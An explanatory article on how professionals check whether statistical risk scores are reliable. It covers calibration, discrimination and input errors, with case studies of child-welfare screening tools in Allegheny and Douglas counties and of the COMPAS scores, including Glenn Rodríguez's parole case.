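# How professionals check whether a risk score is reliable

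## What is a risk score, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely some unwanted outcome is in a given case. A formula or trained computer program, called the risk model, calculates the score from recorded facts, called inputs, such as a borrower's missed payments. Child-welfare agencies use risk scores to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate, and hospitals use them to pick out patients who may get worse. Parole boards use them to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and lenders use them to estimate how likely a borrower is to default.

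The social worker or loan officer who receives a risk score usually did not build the model and often cannot look inside it, so they are left with a few informal checks. They can look for the input behind a surprising score, change an input and run the model again, ask how the model arrived at the score, or compare the score with cases whose outcome they already know. The mistakes these checks can find depend on what a score is and how it goes wrong.

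### From inputs to a score

Take an invented model for a child-welfare hotline. It estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years of a report to the hotline (a "referral"):

log-odds = −3.0
+ 0.3 for each earlier referral
+ 1.0 if an adult on the report has a criminal record
+ 0.7 if a child is under three
+ 0.9 more if both of these hold (a record and a child under three)

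The numbers are weights. In a real model, a fitting procedure finds the weights that best match what happened to families in past cases.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Model builders use them because log-odds, like a sum of weights, can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1.

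Now take a family with four earlier referrals, an adult with a criminal record and no child under three.

1. Add the weights: −3.0 + (4 × 0.3) + 1.0 = −0.8.
2. Turn log-odds into odds: e^(−0.8) is about 0.45.
3. Turn odds into a probability: 0.45 / (1 + 0.45) is about 0.31.

The model gives this family a 31% risk. A family with none of the listed features stays at −3.0, a risk of just under 5%.

Because of the last line of the formula, a criminal record adds 1.0 to the log-odds of a family without a small child and 1.9 to those of a family with one. So even in a model with four weights, no single number describes how much a record counts.

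Many systems don't show the probability. They sort all cases by estimated risk, divide the list into twenty equal groups and show the group's number, from 1 to 20. A score of 20 means that a case is among the 5% with the highest estimated risk, but the outcome may still be unlikely. Where children are rarely removed from their homes, for example, most families who score 20 may never have a child removed.

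### What it takes for a probability to be right

Suppose a model gives 200 families a 10% risk that a court will remove a child, and another 50 families a 40% risk. If courts later remove a child from about 20 families in each group, the predicted rates match the actual ones. Statisticians call this calibration.

Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that don't. Suppose five families get scores of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and courts later remove children from the 40% and 15% families. Pairing each of those two families with each of the other three gives six pairs. The family with the removal has the higher score in five of them, all except the pair of 15% and 30%. The model's "area under the curve" (AUC), the usual measure of discrimination, is therefore five out of six, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5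 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every score in the example would leave the AUC at 0.83, but scores that had matched the actual rates would then be half those rates. A model that gives every family the county's average rate is calibrated, but it can't tell families apart.

Both measures need many cases. Of every hundred families correctly scored at 31%, about 31 will lose a child to foster care, so either outcome for the one family is consistent with its score. A single outcome can disprove only a prediction of 0% or 100%. A run of cases gives stronger evidence. If ten unrelated families all score 31% and none has a removal, the chance of that under a correct model is 0.69 to the tenth power, or about 2%, so it is reasonable to suspect the model is wrong. A caseworker who remembers one family that "proved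 the score wrong" has much weaker evidence.

### A real example: the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk model at its child-welfare hotline since August 2016. The model is probably the most closely studied tool of its kind, and much of the evidence on how professionals treat scores comes from its users. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, call screeners recommend whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"), and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

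The tool estimates only the risk that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county. Its inputs are administrative records on everyone named in the report: past referrals, jail and court records, other county systems' records, and the child's birth record. Race is not an input, though some of the inputs correlate with it. The tool scores each child in the home, and the screener sees only the highest score.

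*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) documents the tool's second version in detail. This version is a larger model of the same kind as the invented one above. Its builders started with 451 candidate inputs and narrowed them to 126 with LASSO, a regression method that drops weak inputs by setting their weights to zero. The AUC was 0.76, which means that when a child whom a court later removed was compared with one whom it did not, the removed child had the higher score about three times in four. Around 55% of referrals with a score of 20 ended in removal within two years.

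These figures also need checking. The builders had reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for the first version. They then found that siblings could have appeared in both the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it, which inflates the AUC. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) gives 0.70 as the corrected figure.

High scores inform the screening decision and also change the procedure. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that in the first version of the tool, a removal score of 18 or more made a report a "mandatory screen-in", although staff could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. The rules in force in April 2024, described in a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, kept the threshold but added an age condition. A score of 18 to 20 set the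 default to investigation if a child under 16 was in the household. A score of 1 to 12 set the default to no investigation if every child was aged seven or older. Supervisors could override both defaults, and regularly did.

The screen shows very little of this. Screeners usually see a number on a bar that runs from green to red. When one of the default rules applies, they see only a label, "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol". The screen does not show the inputs that drove the score, and screeners have had to work out much about the tool for themselves.

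The tool has also changed over time. For the second version, in late 2018, the county dropped records of public benefits such as food assistance, and most of the mental-health and addiction fields, because the incoming data no longer matched the data used to set the weights. It added birth records and the allegations in the current report. A third version followed in July 2019, and Rittenhouse and colleagues still described it as the most recent in 2026. The tool remains in use; in late October 2026 the county's web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described it in the present tense.

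### Four ways a score can mislead

**Input error.** The model works as intended, but the data it receives are wrong, missing or attributed to the wrong person. Allegheny's records sometimes list the same person under two identity numbers. Matching software catches many of these duplicates but not all, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that a score can therefore omit records filed under the second number. In the invented model, suppose three of the family's four referrals are filed under another number. The sum becomes −3.0 + 0.3 + 1.0 = −1.7, and the risk drops from 31% to about 15%, which is plausible enough that the score alone doesn't reveal the error.

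Missing data can be just as easy to overlook. In the Allegheny model, an input is set to zero when the data behind it are missing, though many groups of inputs have an extra marker for missing data. An early fault in the live tool also put false zeros into some inputs. A user could in principle catch an input error, because the evidence is in the case file. Allegheny's screeners have access to the same records the model uses, but they often lack the time to go through them and a display of the values the model used.

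A **model error** occurs when the inputs are correct but the model uses them wrongly. If the builders of the invented model had left out its last line, every family with both a criminal record and a small child would get too low a score, however accurate its file. In a real test set of 13,577 records with known outcomes, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children who were not black seemed to get scores slightly too high compared with those of black children. No screener could have seen that difference by looking at a single family.

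Models can also go wrong after launch. While the first Allegheny version was live, the categories for mental-health diagnoses changed, and some inputs became much more or much less common than in the historical data. The model could then apply a weight based on the old categories to an entry that was accurate under the new ones.

A risk score has a **target mismatch** when the model predicts something other than what the professional has to decide about, even if it predicts it well. The first Allegheny version contained two models, one for removal and one for "re-referral", meaning another call to the hotline within two years about a child whose report staff had screened out. The screen showed whichever score was higher. Vaithianathan and colleagues give the example of two siblings with removal scores of 12 and 7 and re-referral scores of 15 and 11. The screener would see 15, which is a forecast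 of another phone call. Parents in a custody dispute can generate many calls without any serious danger to the child. The county dropped the re-referral model in the second version, partly for that reason.

Removal is a better target, but it is still an institution's decision and only a stand-in for harm. The county argues that the outcome is reasonably independent of the agency because a judge decides, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. The builders also checked the scores against hospital records. Children on high-risk referrals had higher odds of a later hospital visit for injury (1.73 times those of other children) and for abusive injury (1.46 times). As a control, the builders looked at cancer, which a maltreatment score should not predict, and found no strong link overall. These results are decent evidence that the score tracks something beyond the agency's own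 habits, though weaker than the builders' summary suggests. Among children who were not black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, which was statistically significant and slightly above the 1.60 for abusive injury in the same group.

Readers can see a mismatch without any data, but only if the target is described carefully. On its web page, the county says that the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years", which is what staff care about but not quite what the model predicts.

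A risk score can be wrong because its inputs leave out something important that the professional knows. Users often complain about this. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) drew on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When their decisions differed from the scores, the caseworkers said that the algorithm lacked contextual knowledge and put too much weight on history. In an early evaluation, Allegheny's screeners similarly objected that the score did not account for a family whose situation was improving with the help of services.

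Wildeman's transcripts record how caseworkers explain a disagreement, but not whether they were right. A score can lack context without being mistaken. The 31% in the invented example is the rate for all families with four referrals, an adult with a record and no small child, including homes where that adult has moved out. If his leaving lowers the risk, a screener who knows that he left last month has a reason to go below 31%, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. But the screener may not know whether the model already uses that fact. If it does, lowering the estimate because of it counts the fact twice.

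### Is this score right, and is this system reliable?

Users tend to treat these two questions as one, but the answers can differ. The family with three lost referrals has a wrong score, though the model may be excellent. When the diagnosis categories changed, the model started giving some families wrong scores, but a family with no diagnosis under either scheme would have got the same score as before.

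Case correction and fault detection also involve different work. A screener who notices the lost referrals and decides to investigate despite the low score has made a case correction, which means reaching the right decision in one case, but has not learned how many other families have a second identity number. Fault detection means finding out that the system itself is producing wrong scores, and why, and it usually requires comparing cases. Screeners have had little information for such a comparison. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the tool arrived, screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had passed on or screened out, apart from some very rare cases of a death or near-death.

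Impressions of individual scores are hard to interpret because some scores will seem wrong even when the system works properly. In a survey from the tool's first months, nearly three-quarters of Allegheny's call screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they frequently did. Faults in the system may have contributed, and the county fixed two problems with missing and duplicate identity numbers in November 2016. But if 55% of referrals with the top score end in removal, a screener will also see many of the 45% that do not.

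Users' confidence in a score can also change independently of its accuracy. The county at first left the current allegation out of the model because it thought the model was best at long-term risk and screeners could weigh the allegation themselves. It later added the allegation at the staff's request because, by its own account, this "increased their confidence in the score". The change in diagnosis categories did threaten accuracy, and analysts monitoring the tool found it by hand, from shifts in how common certain inputs were across the whole caseload.

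## When do professionals question a score at all?

Professionals usually question a score only when it surprises them. Someone who gets a new score every few minutes has no time to examine each one, so they need a way to tell which scores deserve a second look. In the workplace with the most direct evidence, staff compared the score with their own opinion of the case and moved on if the two matched.

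Wildeman and co-authors Martin Eiermann, Maria Fitzpatrick and Katharine Sadowski transcribed films of caseworkers discussing reports and opening the scores at the child-welfare office of Douglas County, Colorado. The transcripts record what staff said while they were deciding, whereas much other research on risk scores compares decisions with and without a score or asks staff later what they did.

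### A score at the end of the meeting

Douglas County is a wealthy suburb of Denver with about 350,000 people. Each morning, teams of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers review the previous day's reports of abuse or neglect. For each one, they look up the family's earlier contact with child-welfare services and the courts, read the report, discuss it and decide whether to investigate.

In February 2019 the county gave these teams a risk model from the research group behind Allegheny's. Like Allegheny's, it predicts whether a child will be removed into care within two years and gives a score from 1 to 20. At the time of the study, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and children who scored 20 had a 35% chance. Most of the model's 460 inputs come from past child-welfare and public-benefits records. It doesn't use the details of the new allegation and, unlike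 Allegheny's, it doesn't use criminal records.

*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the county decided when to reveal the score. Showing it at the start could save time and make teams less likely to look only for evidence that supports their first impression. But staff worried that teams that saw a high score would choose to investigate without further thought. After trying both orders in a four-week pilot, the county chose to have teams reach a decision before opening the score. So everyone in the filmed meetings who saw a score had already formed an opinion that the score could confirm or contradict.

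Staff had three hours of training. It covered how the model worked and how well it predicted, but much of it was about the rules for using the model. In the transcripts, some caseworkers admitted they hadn't read the training materials, and some didn't know which records the model used. Usually one person in the room could explain what the score meant.

The researchers filmed 52 meetings and could transcribe 41, which covered 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see scores, so staff had scores for only some of those reports, and Wildeman and co-authors do not say how many. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three on the family's history and four and a half on the new allegations. Discussions lasted from one to 40 minutes.

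### What staff did with the score

Caseworkers often guessed the score before they looked at it. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8 and a colleague said 15. The first caseworker asked about the family's history, heard that it was "not too bad", and stuck with 8. Most guesses relied on the family's history. Staff expected a family with 29 earlier contacts to score high and one with none to score low.

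Guessing the score beforehand is useful because people who have committed to a number can't easily pretend later that they expected a different one. But some guesses were based on a mistaken idea of what data the model used. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, even though the model had no criminal records. Teams had looked up court records themselves a few minutes earlier, and they seldom noticed that the model's information was different.

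When a score agreed with the team's decision, staff said that it made sense, or that it "sounds about right", and went on to the next report. Wildeman and co-authors did not see a single case in which anyone questioned such a score, though the transcripts can't show doubts that staff kept to themselves.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated staff. A team that couldn't decide about a complicated report opened the score, found an 8, and learned nothing from it. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". Staff had to make a yes-or-no decision, and a middling score didn't seem to support either answer.

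Next to the score, the screen showed the predicted rate of placement outside the home, but nobody in the transcripts discussed it. For a score of 8, that rate was under 5%, which is low rather than neutral. The middle of the scale also didn't match the middle of Douglas County's own cases, because the model's builders had set the boundaries between scores using the whole Denver area, where families have higher risks on average. Wildeman and co-authors suggest that staff may have overlooked the percentages because the score was more prominent, or found them unhelpful because they differ little across the middle of the scale.

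The longest discussions followed a score far from what the professional expected. Staff then looked for faults in the score and seldom reconsidered their own decision. They made three main arguments against the score.

Caseworkers in the examples most often complained about how the model treated a family's history. They thought it exaggerated the danger in families with long records and missed it in families with none, especially after a recent trigger such as a divorce or a parent stopping medication. One team screened out a report that scored 19 because the concerns in the records were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

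Staff also suspected that the model gave too much weight to particular facts, such as alcohol abuse, allegations of sexual abuse or the presence of a young child, but they could not check this because none of them could see the weights. In one case the parents had reportedly been sober for two weeks, and the team attributed the high score to alcohol abuse.

Finally, teams argued that the model lacked context. They justified four decisions not to investigate by pointing out that the family was already in touch with social workers or that a parent had a referral to a substance-abuse counselor. Another team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child no longer stayed with overnight.

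Staff were right that the model ignored the details of the new allegation, as their training had told them. But the model ignores those details in every report, so this could explain a score that is too high or one that is too low, and it can't help a team tell which scores are wrong. Other explanations were mistaken. One caseworker reasoned that a score was probably low because the family's only record was a single drunk-driving charge, but that charge was not among the model's inputs.

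Caseworkers agreed that a family in which a child had died should get a high score, and one said that if it didn't, there would be a problem with the tool. This came closer to a test of the system than the explanations staff gave for deviant scores, because the caseworker said in advance what result would count against the model. Staff gave those explanations only after they had seen or guessed the score.

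### Did the scores change any decisions?

Wildeman and co-authors found two decisions that changed because of a high score, and in both cases staff went back to evidence they already had. In the first, a team had screened out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and urged colleagues to reconsider. In the second, a team had screened out a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable enough to contact the colleagues handling that referral and propose a single investigation of both.

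The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions to investigate. Each extra point on the scale lowered the estimated log-odds of an investigation by 0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). If there were no link, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 72% of the time.

They took this as confirmation that scores rarely made staff reconsider, but it is weak evidence for that. The estimate is imprecise. By the usual 95% standard, it is compatible with a report that scores 20 having anywhere from a sixth to about three times the odds of investigation of a report that scores 1. A more serious problem is that teams and the model both used the family's history, so the teams' decisions could have matched the scores even if no one had ever opened one. An association, or the lack of one, is therefore better evidence of how closely decisions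 matched scores than of whether the scores influenced anybody.

The county's randomized trial is better suited to that question because it compared teams that could see scores with teams that could not. Staff with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and treated low-risk ones much as before. This fits the transcripts, where both changes of mind followed high scores and led toward an investigation. A research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), drawing on an earlier version of the trial paper, reports that the tool cut the time spent on each report by about 5%, or a little over half a minute of a 12-minute discussion. Staff also relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources. It is unknown whether children were any safer, because the pandemic disrupted the trial and it was too small to detect effects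 on later outcomes.

Staff had expected scores to influence their thinking more. About three months before the launch, caseworkers and managers practiced on recent reports, first deciding without the score and then discussing whether to change their minds. Vaithianathan and colleagues report a strong consensus that scores helped teams look beyond the details of the allegation and think more critically. Several times, participants said they would have thought differently without one. That may well have been true in a practice session held to discuss scores, but scores rarely had this effect in the filmed meetings, where teams had a queue of reports to get through.

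The transcripts come from one county, soon after it introduced the tool, and staff knew that researchers were watching. The county has since updated the model, and its meetings moved online during the pandemic. People who have used a score for years may treat it differently, and so may people in other jobs. The researchers found no sign that caseworkers saw the tool as a threat to their authority. They suggest one reason is that caseworkers have shorter careers and a weaker position than, for example, judges at parole hearings.

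Even within child welfare, agencies differ in which scores they act on. In a randomized trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case records. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found that children with the highest predicted risk then received more services and more foster-care placements, with little change for the rest. In a large county in the western United States, by contrast, scores reduced investigations of low-risk referrals but not of higher-risk ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found this by comparing morning sessions, when teams could see scores, with afternoon sessions, when a technical problem prevented it. The effect, measured across about 130,000 observations, was strongest in the first months and then faded.

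A score can also be useful without making decisions match it more closely. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 4,681 participants in another Colorado agency. Teams could choose whether to open the score, and they opened it for at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, although teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led staff to talk more about family structure and what had changed since earlier reports. Counting how often a score reverses a decision, as one might do with the Douglas transcripts, would miss this kind of benefit.

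Experience also seems to affect whether professionals question a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of child-abuse hotline workers, found that newer workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. One plausible reason is that newer workers have a less definite idea of what the score should be, which would make them less likely to notice a score that doesn't fit the case.

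### What checking only on disagreement misses

Suppose a professional and a model each answer yes or no in the same 1,000 cases. The model is wrong in 15% of them and the professional in 20%. The professional questions the model whenever the two disagree, and never otherwise.

If a model is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases, a professional is wrong in 200, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 30 cases (0.15 × 0.20 = 3%). The model alone is wrong in 120 cases and the professional alone in 170, so they disagree in 290. Because there are only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, and comparing their answers can't distinguish those 30 cases from the ones where both are right.

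Now suppose the error rates stay the same, but the two tend to make the same mistakes and are both wrong in 10% of cases.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Wrong together in 10% of cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| They disagree, so the professional questions the model | 290 | 150 |
| Model errors among the questioned cases | 120 | 50 |
| Professional's errors among the questioned cases | 170 | 100 |
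| They agree, so nobody checks | 710 | 850 |
| Model errors that pass unseen | 30 | 100 |

When the professional and the model make the same errors, the professional disagrees with the model less often and will probably trust it more. But the model is just as inaccurate as before, and the professional now misses two-thirds of its mistakes instead of a fifth.

Professionals with little time still have good reason to question the scores they disagree with, because those scores are more likely to be wrong. The 290 disagreements contain 120 model errors, while 290 cases picked at random would contain about 44. Even when the professional and the model share errors, the 150 disagreements contain 50 model errors, compared with about 23 in a random 150.

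Before the launch in Douglas County, Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated scores for old reports that staff had handled without them. Staff had screened out over 40% of the children who would have scored 20, the top score, and 27% of those screened-out children were reported again and placed in care within two years. Staff had also screened in 46% of the children who would have scored 1, the lowest score, and only 0.3% of those children went into care. These figures don't show whether staff were right when their decisions differed from the score, because placement is an imperfect measure of danger, some investigations may have prevented it, and most of the screened-out children with top scores were not reported again and placed. But the gap between 27% and 0.3% is a strong reason to look again when a team disagrees with the score.

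Looking at a case again helps only if the professional might change their mind. In the independent example, the professional is wrong in 170 of the 290 disagreements with the model. If they defend their own answer every time, as the Douglas teams nearly always did, they finish with 200 wrong decisions, as many as if they had never seen a score. Following the model every time would leave 150 wrong decisions, and settling every disagreement correctly would leave 30, or 100 if the errors overlap.

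Examining only disagreements also makes agreement more reassuring than it should be. A professional who is right 80% of the time can be about 96% sure of an answer that a model shares if their errors are independent (680 of 710 cases), but only about 88% sure if they tend to make the same errors (750 of 850). Staff who examine only disagreements cannot tell which situation they are in. They could learn more by checking a random sample of agreements, provided that they can later establish the right answers. In 100 agreements, they should expect about four shared errors in the first situation and about 12 in the second.

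Nobody has measured how often the model and the teams in Douglas County make the same errors, but there is reason to expect some overlap. Teams look up a family's history in the same state system that supplies the model. If a missing date of birth keeps the county's software from linking a parent to old records, the model gets an incomplete history, and a caseworker who searches the same system may miss those records too. Opening the score last works against this overlap. A team that saw the score first might drift toward it even when it was wrong, leaving less disagreement to prompt a check.

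The county's plans for a second review also relied on disagreement. Managers intended to review reports that a team wanted to screen out despite a high score, and to look back occasionally at low-scoring reports that teams had screened in. Neither review would reach a child in danger whose report had a low score and was screened out. An older rule could reach some of these children, because it requires another supervisor to review any decision to screen out a child under six, whatever the score.

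## How is a surprising score traced back to its inputs?

When a score looks wrong, the user can check whether an incorrect input caused it. Douglas County's caseworkers quickly suggested which facts might be wrong, but a proper check requires a list of the inputs the model received, the original records to compare them with, and a way to run the model again.

### The procedure

1. Write down the expected score before searching. Otherwise it is hard to tell afterwards whether a correction explains the surprise.
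2. List the model's inputs, from its documentation if there is any. If the developer keeps the list secret, the user has to guess.
3. Compare each value the model received with the source record, such as the court file or the birth certificate.
4. Correct every error, change nothing else, and run the model again.
5. Compare the new score with the expected one to see how much of the gap has closed.

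A few faults are common enough to look for in step 3. A record may belong to someone else with the same name. An entry may be out of date, for example because it lists a charge that a court has since dismissed. Somebody may have ticked the wrong box. Software may turn a missing value into a zero, as in Allegheny, where some database queries wrongly returned zero. False zeros are especially hard to notice because "no earlier referrals" is an ordinary answer.

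The family in the invented model has four earlier referrals, an adult with a criminal record and no child under three. A screener who knows the family expects a risk of about 30%, but the screen shows 12%. The list of inputs includes the criminal record but no referrals. In the county's files, the screener finds all four referrals under the mother's maiden name. Restoring them raises the sum from −2.0 to −0.8 and the risk from 12% to 31%, close to what the screener expected.

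If the screener had expected 60%, the same correction would have closed less than half of the gap. The rest could come from a second input error, a model error, missing context, or an expectation that was too high.

A closed gap can also mislead. Suppose the criminal record belongs to another man with the same name.

| Inputs | Sum | Risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| No referrals, criminal record (as first scored) | −2.0 | 12% |
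| Four referrals, criminal record (one error corrected) | −0.8 | 31% |
| Four referrals, no criminal record (both corrected) | −1.8 | 14% |

The original score was almost right because the two errors nearly canceled out. The screener corrected only one error, by restoring the referrals, and more than doubled the score. This mistake is easy to make because someone who thinks a score is too low will look for a missing risk factor and probably stop after finding one that accounts for the difference.

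The remedy is to check every input, which takes a minute for this model but would take far too long for Allegheny's 126 or Douglas County's 460. With a long list, it makes sense to start with the inputs that affect the score most, but the user needs to know the weights to do that.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

COMPAS is a set of risk scales that Northpointe, now called equivant, sells to courts, prisons and jails. Staff complete a questionnaire, partly from the person's own answers, and the software turns it into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret, but a prisoner in New York traced his score to a wrong answer. *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by Rebecca Wexler, then a criminal defense lawyer in New York City, describes his case.

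In July 2016 a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct" as a significant concern, although he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. He also had a job and a place to live waiting for him. He was still in prison for second-degree murder 26 years after police arrested him, at sixteen, for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead.

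New York's version of COMPAS has two inputs on prison misconduct: the official disciplinary record and question 19, which asks the staff member filling in the form whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". The prison's rehabilitation coordinator had ticked "yes" on Rodríguez's form.

Rodríguez could not calculate how that answer had affected his score, so he asked other prisoners to show him their results. One man's form matched his on everything except question 19. Another man had also had a "yes" on that question, but when staff reassessed him and changed only that answer to "no", his score fell from 8 to 1.

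The reassessment is strong evidence because it amounts to running the model twice on one person with one input changed. It doesn't prove that Rodríguez's score would have fallen as far. In the invented model, a criminal record counts for almost twice as much in a family with a small child, and COMPAS could combine inputs in similar ways. The details of the other men's forms also come from Rodríguez. But a drop of seven points on a ten-point scale strongly suggests that the answer mattered in Rodríguez's case too.

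Wexler's two accounts differ on how much this helped him. In the shorter one, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), she wrote that without the weights he could not explain the error's effect or persuade anyone to correct it. Rudin, Wang and Coker relied on that account in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They argued that letting people see their inputs is not enough, and that the scoring method must be open too.

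According to the fuller account in Washington Monthly, Rodríguez did convince the coordinator, who agreed in writing in September 2016 that the answer should change and that the board should not see the original form. But nobody ran the model again. Rodríguez wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance, and he still had the same score when he went back to the board in January 2017. The board released him anyway, and he left prison in mid-May. One commissioner had pointed out how young he was at the time of the crime.

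If the weights had been public, Rodríguez could have calculated the corrected score himself, and staff might have found an exact figure harder to ignore. The prison still would not have had to rescore him. Even with the answer corrected, the score might still have measured the wrong outcome for the board's decision, because it concerned misconduct in prison and the board had to decide about his life outside it.

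Hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS. In *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report on a jail in New Mexico, Severson (2026) notes that the company behind COMPAS has published which variables enter each risk scale but not their weights. Someone with a doubtful score can therefore find out which answers to check, but has to ask the agency to rescore the form to learn whether a wrong answer changed the score.

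### Implausible scores in Florida

Rodríguez started from one form, while Rudin and colleagues looked for signs of input errors across a county. The news organization ProPublica had obtained COMPAS scores for about 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida, but not the answers used to calculate them. It reconstructed each person's criminal history by matching public records on name and date of birth. Rudin and colleagues added records from the county's sheriff and court clerk, then looked for people with serious criminal histories and low scores for violent reoffending.

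Six of the 17 people listed as examples had the lowest possible score of 1. One of the six had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon. Another had nine arrests and an earlier charge of attempted murder, and later faced charges of kidnapping and armed sexual battery.

The developer's guide describes the violence score as a weighted sum that only current age and age at first arrest can lower. A history of violence can only raise it. Rudin and colleagues concluded that some low scores "should be impossible unless inputs have been entered incorrectly or omitted".

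That conclusion is too strong, because a violent history may raise a score without lifting it out of the bottom tenth, especially for an older person, whose score starts lower. The researchers' reconstruction of the model supports this. Age had a large effect on the violence score, while the history of violence seemed to contribute little, and none of the 17 people scored below the minimum that the reconstruction allowed for their age. So the inputs may have been correct and the model may have given long records very little weight. If that makes its predictions worse, the error is in the model, and checking forms would not fix it.

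The researchers might also have had the wrong histories. They acknowledged that their records could be flawed and that the sheriff's office might count past offenses differently. To find out, someone would have to compare the completed questionnaires with the court files, as in step 3, but the researchers did not have the questionnaires.

Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, wrote a reply, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote in part and answer in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. One of its points was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers repeated part of their analysis with arrests, the link between criminal history and the general reoffending score became somewhat clearer, so some of the apparent fault in the scores came from their choice of input. This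 doesn't explain every case, since several people on their list had many arrests as well as many charges.

Northpointe also said that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners, not a technical specification. But a practitioner tracing a score would naturally use the guide to look up the inputs and how they combine.

Northpointe also argued that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues replied that the person being scored does not have this access. In Wisconsin, for example, reports prepared for sentencing had to include a warning that the company would not disclose how it weighs the factors. If Northpointe is right about agencies, though, New York's prison staff had what they needed to rescore Rodríguez.

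Nobody in this exchange had measured how common input errors are in COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues argued that with more than 100 questions, even a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost everyone's form. But if errors are independent, a form with 100 questions has a 63% chance of at least one error and a 26% chance of two or more, so most forms would not contain several. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 article by other researchers, the vast majority of the 137 items record a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. Rudin and colleagues count at most 26 that are used in the violence score. With a 1% error rate, about 23% of violence scores would then contain a wrong entry, and many of those entries would barely change the score. That would still be a lot of people, but the 1% is only an illustration.

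Simpler tools have input errors too. Rudin and colleagues describe a defendant in California who killed a bystander after a court released him before trial. Someone had entered too low a value for his criminal history. The scoring system was very simple, which makes such a mistake easier to find, but only if somebody checks the entry before the decision.

### Blaming the wrong cause

A later study of the same Florida data shows that the obvious explanation for a surprising score can be wrong. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested the rule that if one person is at least as risky as another on every input, the first person's score should not be lower. They applied it to 11,671 records, using age, age at first arrest, sex, number of earlier offenses and whether the person had a partner. Only about 2% of the violence scores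 on the ten-point scale were consistent with the rule.

The researchers thought it more likely that the dataset lacked important inputs than that staff had entered the facts wrongly or that COMPAS was using them erratically. In an example based on theirs, a 25-year-old woman with two earlier offenses scores 4, while a 30-year-old woman with one scores 5. Judging by age and offenses alone, the older woman should score lower, but she has a much worse drug problem that the dataset does not record. The 2% is also less serious than it sounds, because a single odd record can make many others fail the test. If one older person with no earlier offenses has a very high score, every apparently riskier person with a lower score conflicts with that record.

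The researchers found an error in a step that comes after the inputs. COMPAS first calculates a "raw" score, then converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a reference group. In the dataset, some people had a lower number than others with the same or a lower raw score. A person's answers and raw score could therefore be correct while the number in their record was wrong, and checking the questionnaire would not reveal the error.

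Some such mistakes may exist only in the data ProPublica received and never have reached the officials who used the scores. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) warn in *It's COMPASlicated* that datasets from pretrial risk tools can contain many measurement biases and errors. Someone who checks a score against a research dataset, or any other copy of the records, may find an error that was never in the model's own inputs.

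An agency can make an even earlier mistake by choosing the wrong score, in which case every input could still be correct. In the same reply, Rudin and colleagues write that officials in Broward County used a score designed for parole to make decisions about release before trial.

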